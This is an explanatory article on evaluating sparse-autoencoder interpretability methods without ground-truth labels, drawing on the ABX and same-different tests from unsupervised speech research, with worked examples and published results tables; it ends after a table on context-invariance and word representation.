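# Evaluating interpretability methods without ground-truth labels: lessons from unsupervised speech research

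## The shared problem: finding units that nobody has labelled

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal workings. One popular family of tools takes the network's internal numbers and produces a list of candidate parts, such as one that responds to Arabic text and another that responds to legal terms. It is hard to tell whether the network really uses those parts, because nobody has a list of the right ones. Speech researchers faced a similar problem around 2015, when they set out to build systems that find the sounds and words of a language from recordings alone and had to decide how to grade them. How far their grading methods apply to interpretability depends on what the two problems have in common and on one large difference between them.

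### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list on. These intermediate lists are the network's activations, and each position in a list is loosely called a neuron. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the main stream of activations holds 512 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one).

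Most neurons don't have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look instead for features, which are properties that a network represents and uses in its computation, whether or not any neuron corresponds to them.

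A feature is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but this seemed too broad because "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. Counting only properties that humans understand seemed too narrow, since a protein-folding model might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described yet. They worked with a definition of features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, but conceded that it was slightly circular and advised against getting attached to it. This makes scoring difficult, because researchers have no inventory of features like the inventory of vowels that two phoneticians can refer to when they disagree about a recording.

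The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by that feature's strength. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

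A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, which would limit Pythia-70M to 512 features per layer. But if the directions can be slightly off perpendicular, the number that fits grows exponentially with *n*. A network's use of this extra room is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

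This arrangement makes features interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully on also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbouring direction, as if the neighbours were faintly on too. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features rarely occur together.

A network with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with the example of three colours in a two-dimensional space. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes the number of features that models use as poorly understood.

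### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second, much simpler network that learns from the activations of the first. Given an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, it computes

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

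The vector $\mathbf{a}$ has one entry per latent. A latent is a candidate for a feature, and its direction is a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$; all the columns together make up the dictionary. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so most latents can be completely off for a given input, and the $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned offsets. The output $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is an attempt to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ out of the few latents that are on. Training minimises a loss, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, wrote in this form:

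$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its rebuilt version. The second adds up the strengths of all the active latents, which pushes the SAE to explain each vector with few of them, and $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Cunningham and colleagues also held every dictionary direction at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the second term for free, by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. (Some newer versions drop the penalty and simply fix the number of latents that may be on.)

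SAEs are attractive because training them requires no labels, only activations, which are easy to collect in large numbers. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a single layer of 512 neurons to train dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. They had to choose those sizes themselves, since the loss doesn't indicate how many features the layer has.

It also doesn't indicate whether a given latent is one of them. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are often on together, each at strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each feature rebuilds the vector exactly, with a sparsity term of 1 + 1 = 2 (times $\alpha$). Now add a latent that points halfway between the two. It rebuilds the same vector exactly on its own, at strength √2, which lowers the sparsity term to about 1.41 (times $\alpha$). The loss therefore favours a latent that represents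 the two features occurring together rather than either feature. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, who introduced a suite of eight SAE evaluations in *SAEBench*, list this kind of composition among the known problems with using sparsity as a proxy for quality. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better dictionary either, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso constructed artificial cases in which a wrong dictionary reconstructs better than the right one.

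A second gap is that the loss only compares $\mathbf{x}$ with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, so it does not depend on what the later layers do with $\mathbf{x}$. As Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, an SAE could in theory learn structure that is present in the training text but plays no part in the network's function.

In 2023 they also looked for a single number to guide their work, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. A measure based on total information seemed principled, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked. They relied instead on a combination of reading examples, checking how often latents fire, reconstruction error and toy models. Chanin (2026) starts from much the same premise in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, that the field relies on proxies because the true features of a language model are unknown.

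### Finding sounds and words without text

Conventional speech recognition needs thousands of hours of transcribed audio to learn from. Kamper (2016), in *Unsupervised neural and Bayesian models for zero-resource speech processing*, observed that most companies therefore concentrate on the few hundred most common languages, out of about 7,000. Recordings are much easier to get than transcriptions. Infants learn the sounds and words of their language well before they learn to read, which shows that recordings can be enough, at least in principle.

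Fluent speech has no pauses between words, so finding them is harder than a literate adult may expect. Kamper's example is that "stuffy nose" and "stuff he knows" sound alike when said quickly. The same word also varies between speakers in pitch, timing and accent. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains that text is already divided into symbols from a finite set, whereas a speech signal is continuous and has no such vocabulary. A system that starts from audio has to work out where units begin and end, which stretches of sound are instances of the same unit, and how many units there are. Anyone who trains an SAE on activations faces the same problems, except for finding the boundaries.

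The Zero Resource Speech Challenges, a series of open competitions that began in 2015, turned this into a shared task. The long-term goal, according to *Self-supervised language learning from raw audio* (2022), a retrospective on the series, was a full speech processing system built from raw audio with no text and no expert labels such as phonemes or dictionaries. (A phoneme is a sound category that distinguishes words in a language, like the vowels of "bag" and "beg".) The editions asked for different pieces of it:

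- In 2015, systems had to discover units smaller than words, and also word-like units, in untranscribed speech.
- The 2017 edition kept both goals; for word discovery, teams developed their systems on English, French and Mandarin and then had to run them on two surprise languages, German and Wolof.
- The 2019 edition, under the name "TTS without T" (text-to-speech without the text), asked for a code of discrete units from which a synthesiser could speak the same sentence in another person's voice.
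- In 2020 the organisers reopened the word-discovery task of 2017 and the synthesis task of 2019.
- The 2021 edition asked for a language model learned directly from audio, and offered up to 60,000 hours of English audiobooks to learn from.
- A further 2021 track, which *ZR-2021VG* (2021) sets out, allowed systems to learn from images or video alongside the speech, still without transcriptions.

### Who holds the answers

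The "zero" in the name applies to the systems. Participants in 2021 could train on any audio, provided they used no textual labels other than speaker identity (Dunbar, Bernard and colleagues, 2021, *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021*). The organisers, however, had gold labels (reference answers), which were transcriptions marking which phoneme occurs at which moment of a recording.

They relied on these labels both to score a system's output and to build the tests. *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2020* (Dunbar, Karadayi and colleagues, 2020) describes how, when a system proposed a stretch of audio as a word, the scoring software looked up which phonemes the transcription listed for that stretch. The ABX test checks whether a recording lies closer to another of its own category than to one of a different category. It uses short stretches of speech, such as [aba] and [apa], that differ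 only in the middle phoneme. Cutting such pairs out of a corpus requires knowing where every phoneme is. The test therefore depends on labels, even though the system under test needs no knowledge of phonemes and no one has to train a classifier on top of it. For Indonesian, the surprise language in the synthesis task, participants could not compute their own scores and had to submit their output through the challenge website.

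Interpretability researchers have no such withheld labels to check their results against, because nobody can transcribe an activation vector the way a Wolof speaker can transcribe a recording of Wolof.

Researchers have two substitutes for ground-truth labels. One is to build an artificial model and plant known features in it. Chanin used a synthetic model with 16,384 known feature directions, so he could compare an SAE's dictionary with the true features. How far such results apply to a language model depends on how closely the synthetic model resembles it. The other substitute is to label the text that goes into a real network, for example by marking which tokens are in Arabic or which biographies are of doctors. These labels are accurate and plentiful, but they describe the input, so they don't establish whether the network has one feature for "Arabic", five features for different aspects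 of Arabic, or some category that cuts across the ones people use.

Copying the speech design directly would therefore mean testing an SAE against human categories, which assumes that the network uses the same ones. The speech organisers did not need that assumption, because their systems were supposed to learn the language and phonemes are part of the language. An SAE is supposed to learn the structure of the network, which may not match human categories.

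### Three things a score might show

When an SAE or a speech system does well on a test, the result could mean any of several things, which are easy to confuse.

The weakest is that the representation carries a distinction, meaning that items from two categories have measurably different representations. Even a raw recording meets this standard for "bag" and "beg", since listeners can hear the difference.

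A stronger result is that a single unit, such as one latent or one discovered code, represents the category consistently across contexts. A representation can carry a distinction without having such a unit. Dunbar and colleagues cautioned in 2021 that their ABX test, which always compares sounds in the same phonetic context, does not measure this consistency.

We can also ask whether the model uses the distinction, meaning that changing this part of the representation changes the model's output in the way its supposed meaning predicts. This needs its own test because a network may well hold information that its later layers don't use.

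The small model studied by Bricken and colleagues clearly carries information about Arabic script, but no neuron is devoted to it. The neuron that correlates best with their Arabic latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part, and the latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. The latent is much more specific to Arabic than that neuron. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. However, it doesn't fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fires instead. The percentages don't show whether the SAE has split one feature or the model keeps two separate features. To test whether the model uses the latent, the researchers subtracted its contribution and ran the rest of the model, and the predictions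 of Arabic tokens got worse.

The researchers could measure how well the latent matched Arabic only because Arabic script has its own range of character codes, which serves as a ready-made label. They chose their examples partly for this reason, and they note that a latent for, say, text about fantasy games would be much harder to check this way. Subtracting a direction from the network needs no label, which gives interpretability an advantage over speech research, where nobody can remove a phoneme from English and observe the effect. But subtracting almost any direction will change the output. The experiment supports interpreting the latent as "Arabic" only because the researchers could say beforehand which predictions should get worse and could tell afterwards which tokens were Arabic.

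## The ABX test: is X closer to A or to B?

The main score for discovered sounds in the Zero Resource challenges began as a test of human hearing. In 1950 two Bell Labs researchers, W. A. Munson and Mark Gardner, described a procedure in which a listener hears three sounds in turn, A, B and X, and judges whether X was more like A or B. A listener who can't hear any difference will still be right about half the time. Audio engineers use the same procedure to test whether people can tell a compressed recording from the original.

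In 2013, Schatz, Peddinti and colleagues replaced the listener with a calculation in *Evaluating speech features with the Minimal-Pair ABX task*. A speech system turns the three recordings into numbers, and a program checks whether X's numbers are nearer to A's or B's. They tried it on 6,839 recordings of American English syllables, each a consonant plus a vowel, spoken in isolation by 20 people. In a typical trial, A was "ba", B was "ga", and X was "ba" from another speaker, so the right answer was A. A sequel, *Evaluating speech features with the Minimal-Pair ABX task (II)*, used the test to measure how well speech features resist noise.

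The organisers of the first Zero Resource challenge adapted the test to running speech in 2015. In 2021, Dunbar and colleagues noted that it had not changed fundamentally since then. Researchers have now applied it to text, as in *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (2025).

### From recordings to an error rate

The scorer first needs pairs of sounds that differ in one phoneme. Word pairs like "beg" and "bag" would be ideal, but a small corpus contains too few of them. *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2015* (Versteegh, Thiollière et al., 2015) therefore used triphones, which are sequences of three phonemes that need not be words. Two triphones form a test pair when they differ only in the middle phoneme, as "beg" and "bag" do, or "api" and "ati".

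The system under test converts each whole recording into a sequence of vectors, called frames, typically one for every 10 or 20 milliseconds of sound. The scorer then looks up the start and end times of each triphone in the gold transcription and cuts out the frames in between. These frames represent one token of "bag", meaning one occasion on which someone said it, as a short sequence of vectors.

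To compare two frames $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, the scorer usually takes the angle between them:

$$\theta(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \arccos \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

Two frames that point the same way are 0 degrees apart, and perpendicular frames are 90 degrees apart.

Comparing whole tokens takes one more step, because people speak at different speeds and one "bag" may have 18 frames while another has 25. Dynamic time warping solves this by stretching the two sequences until they match as well as possible. It keeps the frames in order but lets one frame pair up with several. If $c_{i,j}$ is the cost of the cheapest way to match the first $i$ frames of one token with the first $j$ frames of the other, then

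$$c_{i,j} = \theta(\mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{v}_j) + \min\big(c_{i-1,j},\; c_{i,j-1},\; c_{i-1,j-1}\big)$$

The three options inside the minimum correspond to moving forward one frame in the first token, in the second, or in both. Suppose each frame were a single number, compared by plain difference instead of by angle. A slow token with frames 0, 4, 4, 1 and a fast one with frames 0, 4, 1 would match perfectly, because both 4s in the slow token can pair with the single 4 in the fast one. Comparing them position by position would pair the slow token's second 4 with the fast token's 1 and leave the slow token's last frame unpaired. The distance $d$ between the two tokens is the average frame distance along the best match.

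The scorer can now run the trials. Let $A$ be all the tokens of one triphone and $B$ all the tokens of the other. Hallap, Dupoux and Dunbar (2022), in *Evaluating context-invariance in unsupervised speech representations*, write the score as

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,(|A|-1)\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \sum_{x \in A \setminus \{a\}} \Big( \mathbb{1}_{d(a,x) < d(b,x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}_{d(a,x) = d(b,x)} \Big)$$

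The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition beside it holds and 0 otherwise. The sums run over every triple in which $a$ and $x$ are different tokens from $A$ and $b$ comes from $B$. Each triple adds one point if $x$ is nearer to $a$, half a point if there is a tie, and nothing if $x$ is nearer to $b$. The fraction in front divides the total by the number of triples.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a system places each token at a single point on a line, with two tokens of "bag" at 1 and 3 and two tokens of "beg" at 4 and 6. Taking X and A from "bag" and B from "beg" gives four triples:

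| X ("bag") | A ("bag") | B ("beg") | X to A | X to B | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | yes |

Three of the four succeed, so $\Delta$ is 0.75. The scorer then swaps the roles and takes X and A from "beg". This time only the "beg" at 4 fails, because it is nearer to the "bag" at 3 than to the "beg" at 6, so the result is again 0.75. Averaging the two directions and subtracting from 1 gives an ABX error of 25%. Perfect discrimination would give an error of 0%, and chance would give 50%.

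Multiplying all four positions by ten would not change this result, because the test only compares two distances within each triple. *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing* (2021) gives this as one reason for using the test, since the scale of the distances can vary between simulations.

The half point for ties matters most for systems that output discrete codes, where many distances are exactly equal. It also prevents two easy ways of cheating. A system that gives every sound the same code produces only ties and scores 50%. So does a system that gives every frame its own code, provided all codes are equally far apart. The first case can also arise by accident. *Sampling strategies in Siamese Networks for unsupervised speech representation learning* (Riad, Dancette and colleagues, 2018) reports that a network trained only to bring recordings of the same word together, and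 not to push different words apart, tended to map all speech to the same point, and its ABX score fell to chance.

A corpus contains many pairs like "bag" and "beg", so the last step is to average over them. Versteegh and colleagues averaged first over speakers, then over the contexts in which a given pair of middle phonemes occurs (b_g, r_d, f_s and so on), and finally over pairs of phonemes. This keeps contrasts that occur often in the recordings from dominating the total. The order is a matter of convention. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in their paper on *fastabx*, a software library for the test, describe the usual order as contexts before speakers.

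### Same speaker or different speakers

The same word spoken by two people can differ more acoustically than two different words spoken by one person. The challenges therefore reported two scores. In the within-speaker condition, one person speaks A, B and X, while in the across-speaker condition, one person speaks A and B and another speaks X.

The across-speaker condition can reveal a fault that the within-speaker condition misses. Suppose one speaker's tokens of "bag" all lie at 1 and those of "beg" at 4, while a second speaker's voice shifts both up by 3, to 4 and 7. The two words are perfectly separate within each speaker, so the within-speaker error is 0%. When A and B come from the first speaker and X from the second, a trial with "bag" as X fails because X lies exactly where the first speaker's "beg" does. A trial with "beg" as X still passes, since 7 is nearer to 4 than to 1. Half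 the trials fail, so the across-speaker error is 50%.

The 2015 results show a milder version of this. Versteegh and colleagues used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) as a baseline. MFCCs are a standard method of summarising the spectrum of each 25-millisecond window of sound in 13 numbers, without any learning. The topline was the output of a conventional speech recogniser trained on transcribed speech. The last row below is a later system by Riad and colleagues, a network trained on pairs of recordings that another unsupervised program had judged to be the same word.

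| ABX error (%) | English, within | English, across | Xitsonga, within | Xitsonga, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 15.6 | 28.1 | 19.1 | 33.8 |
| Supervised recogniser | 12.1 | 16.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Riad and colleagues | 10.4 | 17.2 | 9.4 | 15.2 |

For MFCCs, changing the speaker nearly doubles the error. For the recogniser the gap is much smaller.

The English topline is weak. The recogniser got 26.4% of phonemes wrong on the English recordings, which were casual conversation, and 7.5% wrong on recordings of people reading aloud in Xitsonga, a language of southern Africa. Riad and colleagues' network, which used no transcriptions, beat the English topline on the within-speaker test. The topline therefore shows what supervised technology could do with that audio. The best possible score comes from gold transcriptions. If each frame carries the label of its phoneme, two tokens of "bag"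 differ only in how long each label lasts. Time warping removes that difference, so the error is exactly 0%.

The ABX test can also measure whether a representation separates speakers instead of phonemes. In 2013, Schatz and colleagues used it this way to test RASTA, a filter that suppresses steady parts of the sound. Adding RASTA to MFCCs lowered the error on phonemes across speakers from 17.8% to 16.7% but raised the error on telling speakers apart from 17.7% to 21%. The filter evidently helps with phonemes partly by discarding information about who is talking. Poli and colleagues found the same trade-off in modern networks. HuBERT and WavLM, two self-supervised speech models, both became worse at telling speakers apart after fine-tuning with a method designed to remove speaker differences.

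Poli and colleagues describe all such variants with three settings. A test is ON the property that A and X share and B lacks, BY any property that all three share, and ACROSS any property that A and B share but X does not. The across-speaker test from the challenges is ON phoneme, BY context and ACROSS speaker. In 2013 Schatz and colleagues also ran a version across contexts, in which X had a different neighbouring sound from A and B, but the challenges kept the context fixed.

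### Why the designers avoided a trained classifier

Schatz and colleagues objected to the more obvious test for phonemes, which is to train a classifier to read them off the representation and count its mistakes. They said this needs a large labelled corpus, which many languages don't have. They also worried that the classifier's statistical assumptions would suit some kinds of representation better than others.

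Their other objection was that a good classifier can make up for a bad representation. For the four tokens on the line, a classifier trained with labels can put a boundary at 3.5, with both tokens of "bag" below it and both tokens of "beg" above, and make no mistakes. The ABX error for the same four points is 25%. Versteegh and colleagues thought the ABX figure was more relevant for their purposes, since a system that must discover sounds without labels can't use them to place the boundary. It can only use the distances between tokens, and the "bag" at 3 is closest to a "beg".

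Avoiding a classifier also made very different systems comparable. The 2015 entries could be discrete transcriptions, probabilities over sound classes or continuous vectors, and could have any number of dimensions. ABX only requires a distance between tokens. For discrete codes, the scorer can turn each code into a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that two frames are 0 degrees apart if they share a code and 90 degrees apart if they don't.

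This reasoning is less convincing for activations inside a neural network. The next layer has learned weights, so it can pick out one direction in an activation vector and ignore the others, much as a classifier does. A distinction may add little to the distance between two vectors and still be easy for that layer to use. A high ABX error therefore shows that the distinction is not among the main things that separate the vectors, but it doesn't show that the network is unable to use it.

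### An older alternative: same or different?

ABX replaced the same-different test, which also needs no classifier. In that test, the scorer measures the distance between every pair of words in a test set and labels any pair closer than some threshold as two tokens of the same word. *Multilingual and Unsupervised Subword Modeling for Zero-Resource Languages* (Hermann, Kamper and Goldwater, 2018) explains how this becomes a score. At each threshold, the scorer computes precision, the share of accepted pairs that really are the same word, and recall, which in earlier work was the share of all same-word pairs that were accepted. Hermann and colleagues computed recall only over same-word pairs from different speakers, to focus the score on how robust the features are to a change of speaker. Raising the threshold from zero traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under this curve is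 the average precision, which Hallap and colleagues call mean average precision (MAP), and a higher value is better.

The closest two of the four tokens on the line are the "bag" at 3 and the "beg" at 4, a distance of 1. A threshold between 1 and 2 accepts only that pair, and they are different words, so precision is zero. A threshold between 2 and 3 also accepts the two correct pairs, which raises precision to two thirds and recall to 100%.

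Schatz and colleagues preferred ABX for three reasons:

- An error rate is easier to interpret than the area under a curve.
- The same-different score depends on which words happen to be in the corpus, since a set with many long and dissimilar words is easier than one full of near-rhymes. ABX compares chosen pairs, so the difficulty stays under control and scores are easier to compare between corpora and languages.
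- They could estimate the uncertainty of each error rate by resampling the speakers, and so test whether the difference between two systems was significant.

The same-different test also applies one distance threshold to the whole vocabulary. Suppose tokens of "bag" lie 10 apart and at least 20 from every other word, while tokens of "beg" lie 1 apart and 2 from those of "big". Both "bag" and "beg" get perfect ABX scores, because their tokens are closer to each other than to any other word. But any threshold high enough to count two tokens of "bag" as the same word will also count "beg" and "big" as the same word. So MAP is higher when distances are comparable across words, which ABX doesn't require.

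Hermann and colleagues saw advantages in the older test. It checks whether two recordings contain the same word, which is directly useful for searching audio, and its mistakes are easier to inspect. ABX gives a single, rather abstract number averaged over all triphones, which are rarely whole words. The team also ran both tests on the same five sets of features, which they believed nobody had done before, and the results mostly agreed. On English, MFCCs had an across-speaker ABX error of 28.4% and an average precision of 19.1%, while features from a recogniser trained on other languages had 18.0% and 60.2%.

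A change that barely affects ABX error can still greatly improve average precision. On Xitsonga, Hermann and colleagues took a network trained on pairs of matching words and added a correction for the length of each speaker's vocal tract. ABX error fell only from 23.8% to 22.6%, but average precision more than doubled, from 22.8% to 47.4%. The correction would have seemed minor from ABX alone. Five systems in two languages are too few to say how often this happens.

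### From 28% to 4%

Scores improved quickly once self-supervised networks arrived. The baseline for the 2021 challenge used contrastive predictive coding (CPC), in which a network learns from raw audio by trying to pick out the frames that really come next from a set of decoys. A second step, called *k*-means, sorted the resulting vectors into 50 clusters and replaced each vector with the number of its cluster, which turned speech into a string of discrete units. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020), in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*, give the ABX errors at each stage, on recordings of English audiobooks:

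| ABX error (%) | Within, clean | Within, other | Across, clean | Across, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 10.95 | 13.55 | 20.94 | 29.4 |
| CPC vectors | 3.41 | 4.85 | 4.18 | 7.64 |
| The 50 discrete units | 6.38 | 10.22 | 8.26 | 14.86 |
| Gold phoneme labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Other" is the less clean part of the collection. Some of the improvement since 2015 comes from easier audio. MFCCs, which hadn't changed, had an across-speaker error of 28.1% on the 2015 conversations and 20.94% on clean audiobooks. But on the same clean recordings, CPC cut the error to 4.18%, about a fifth of the MFCC error.

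Baseline errors on the English triphone test were between 3% and 8%, and several entries did slightly better, so Dunbar and colleagues wrote that the test was approaching what one might consider "solved".

Readers interested in discovered units have a more important reason for caution than the fixed context. Dunbar and colleagues describe their baseline scores as those of the 50 discrete units, but the published error range of 3% to 8% matches Nguyen and colleagues' figures for the continuous CPC vectors. The discrete units, which a language model would learn from, have error rates of 6% to 15%, about twice as high, so the test was close to solved only for the vectors.

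Nguyen and colleagues also used ABX to decide how many clusters to use as units. They kept 50 because both smaller and larger numbers gave worse scores. Training used no phoneme labels, but the labels still influenced the system's design through the ABX score.

The software also had a fault. The 2021 challenge computed its scores with code from Libri-Light, an earlier collection of audiobook recordings, because that code was much faster than ABXpy, the original program. While writing fastabx, Poli and colleagues discovered that the Libri-Light code always left out the last frame of each triphone. The cause was a common programming mistake, a range that stops just before its last index instead of including it.

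The effect of losing a frame depends on the time between frames. The CPC baseline has a frame every 10 milliseconds, so a triphone lasting 200 milliseconds has about 20 frames. The code kept 19 of them, which is unlikely to have changed the scores much. A model with a frame every 80 milliseconds has only two or three frames for the same triphone, so losing one removes a large part of the evidence. Poli and colleagues single out frame steps of 40 and 80 milliseconds as especially problematic. Their library reproduces ABXpy's results exactly and runs in about two minutes a test that took ABXpy more than two hours. It also accepts any labelled property, whereas the Libri-Light code could only run the phoneme test.

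### What the scorer has to supply

An ABX score requires known categories and labels precise enough to say where each example starts and stops, neither of which comes from the system under test. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that this is demanding even for a benchmark intended to help languages with few resources, since building the test sets takes a phonetic dictionary and aligned speech. The test also can't reveal a new category, because if a system had discovered some regularity in speech that phoneticians had missed, no triple would test for it.

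The other is a distance. For most systems, Versteegh and colleagues recommended cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between frames. For systems that output probabilities, they recommended KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Participants could supply their own distance as long as they hadn't obtained it through supervised training, which would have reintroduced the classifier.

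The choice of distance measure can decide the result. Suppose a system's vectors for "bag" and "beg" frames all point in the same direction, but the "beg" vectors are twice as long. Straight-line distance separates the two words perfectly. Angular distance is zero for every pair, so every trial is a tie and the error is 50%. A researcher who applies ABX to a language model's activations has to make this choice without a phonetician's knowledge of which differences ought to count.

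The angle also depends on the whole vectors, which limits what the ABX score can show about individual units. Rotating all the vectors together preserves the angles between them, and so the ABX error, but makes each coordinate a mixture of the old ones. A coordinate that responded to a single vowel before the rotation may respond a little to a dozen phonemes after it. A representation with an ABX error of 3% could therefore have a separate coordinate for each phoneme or no coordinate specific to any phoneme.

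## When the surrounding sounds change: a hidden weakness of ABX

The same vowel sounds different in different words because the mouth is still moving away from the last sound and already preparing for the next. In "tan", for example, some air escapes through the nose during the vowel, ahead of the "n", which doesn't happen in "bag". Phoneticians call this coarticulation. A transcription leaves out the difference and uses the same symbol for both vowels. A representation is context-invariant if it also stays the same when the neighbouring sounds change.

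The challenges' ABX test couldn't measure context-invariance, because A, B and X always had the same neighbouring sounds. According to Hallap and colleagues, the organisers chose that design partly to avoid scoring very short stretches of sound and partly because context-invariance seemed a lot to demand.

### Two systems that pass for different reasons

Suppose a system assigns code 17 to the vowel in "bag", 18 to the one in "beg", 52 to the one in "tan" and 53 to the one in "ten". It gets a perfect score on "bag" against "beg" and on "tan" against "ten", even though it has no single code for the vowel that "bag" and "tan" share. If the context can vary, X can be the vowel in "bag", A the vowel in "tan" and B the vowel in "ten". All three codes differ, so the trial is a tie.

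A second system describes each vowel with two numbers. The first is 0 for a vowel between "b" and "g" and 10 for a vowel between "t" and "n". The second is 0 for the vowel of "bag" and 1 for the vowel of "beg". By straight-line distance, this system also has a perfect score when the context is fixed. When the context varies, the vowel of "bag" is 10 away from the vowel of "tan" but only 1 away from the vowel of "beg", so that trial fails.

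If there are many recordings and all combinations are equally common, both systems have a free-context error of 25%. But the second system has a number that identifies the vowel perfectly in every context, and the first has no such number. A high free-context error therefore shows that context has a large effect on the distances, but the representation may still have a context-invariant part.

### HuBERT's error more than quadruples

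Hallap and colleagues cut out single phonemes instead of triphones and ran the ABX test twice, first with the same neighbours for all three items and then with no restriction on the neighbours. They scored eight learned representations from the 2021 challenge, along with a plain spectrogram. These are some of their results on the cleaner audiobook recordings:

| ABX error (%) | Same speaker, context fixed | Same speaker, context free | Different speakers, context fixed | Different speakers, context free |
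|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 1.56 | 7.26 | 2.13 | 8.04 |
| CPC | 1.99 | 7.15 | 2.72 | 7.29 |
| Spectrogram | 12.41 | 21.13 | 19.09 | 24.85 |

The errors in the first column are low, so single phonemes are long enough to score. Letting the surrounding sounds vary raises HuBERT's error from 1.56% to 7.26%, while changing the speaker raises it only to 2.13%. Even when the speaker changes on the less clean recordings, the error is still only 4.78%.

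Hallap and colleagues observe that error rises most for the best models when the context varies, and suggest that the way these models are trained favors good performance within a fixed context. The rise is larger for the better model in relative terms, since HuBERT's error grows by a factor of 4.7 and the spectrogram's by only 1.7. In percentage points, however, the spectrogram's error rises more, by 8.7 points compared with 5.7 for HuBERT. HuBERT makes 87% fewer errors than the spectrogram when the context is fixed and 66% fewer when it is free. HuBERT is therefore a real improvement on both tests, but the standard test, which fixes the context, overstates the improvement.

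### Were the time stamps to blame?

A simple timing mismatch might also have explained the result, so it had to be ruled out. The scorer cuts out each phoneme at the start and end times in the gold transcription. A network might keep the phonemes in order but represent each one slightly late, so the cut would include part of the previous sound. This does little harm when the context is fixed, because all three items include the same wrong sound, but when the context is free to vary, the wrong sounds differ and can affect the comparison.

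Dynamic time warping can compensate for small misalignments, so Hallap and colleagues replaced it with a method that is more sensitive to them, a weighted average of each phoneme's frames in which the middle frames count most. If misalignment were the problem, this should make the errors clearly worse. They checked the method on gold phoneme labels after moving about half the boundaries. With a shift of two frames, averaging raised the free-context error from 2.95% to 4.46%, so the method can detect misalignment.

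For HuBERT, the same change raised the free-context error only from 7.26% to 7.86%, and for CPC it lowered the error from 7.15% to 6.91%. The results with shifted labels are another reason to rule out the time stamps as the explanation. However far the boundaries moved, freeing the context always added less than two points to the error, compared with 5.7 points for HuBERT.

### Does it matter for words?

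The team then tested whether context-invariance helps a system to represent whole words. They averaged the frames of each spoken word into one vector and computed the mean average precision (MAP), the same-or-different score in which higher is better. To make the representations more dependent on context, they blurred them, replacing each frame with the average of the 3, 5 or 7 frames around it. These figures are for different speakers and clean recordings:

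| | HuBERT | HuBERT, blurred over 7 frames | CPC | CPC, blurred over 7 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (%) | 48.25 | 42.90 | 32.93 | 31.66 |
| ABX error, context free (%) | 8.04 | 15.34 | 7.29 | 9.34 |
| ABX error, context fixed (%) | 2.13 | 3.20 | 2.72 | 3.05 |

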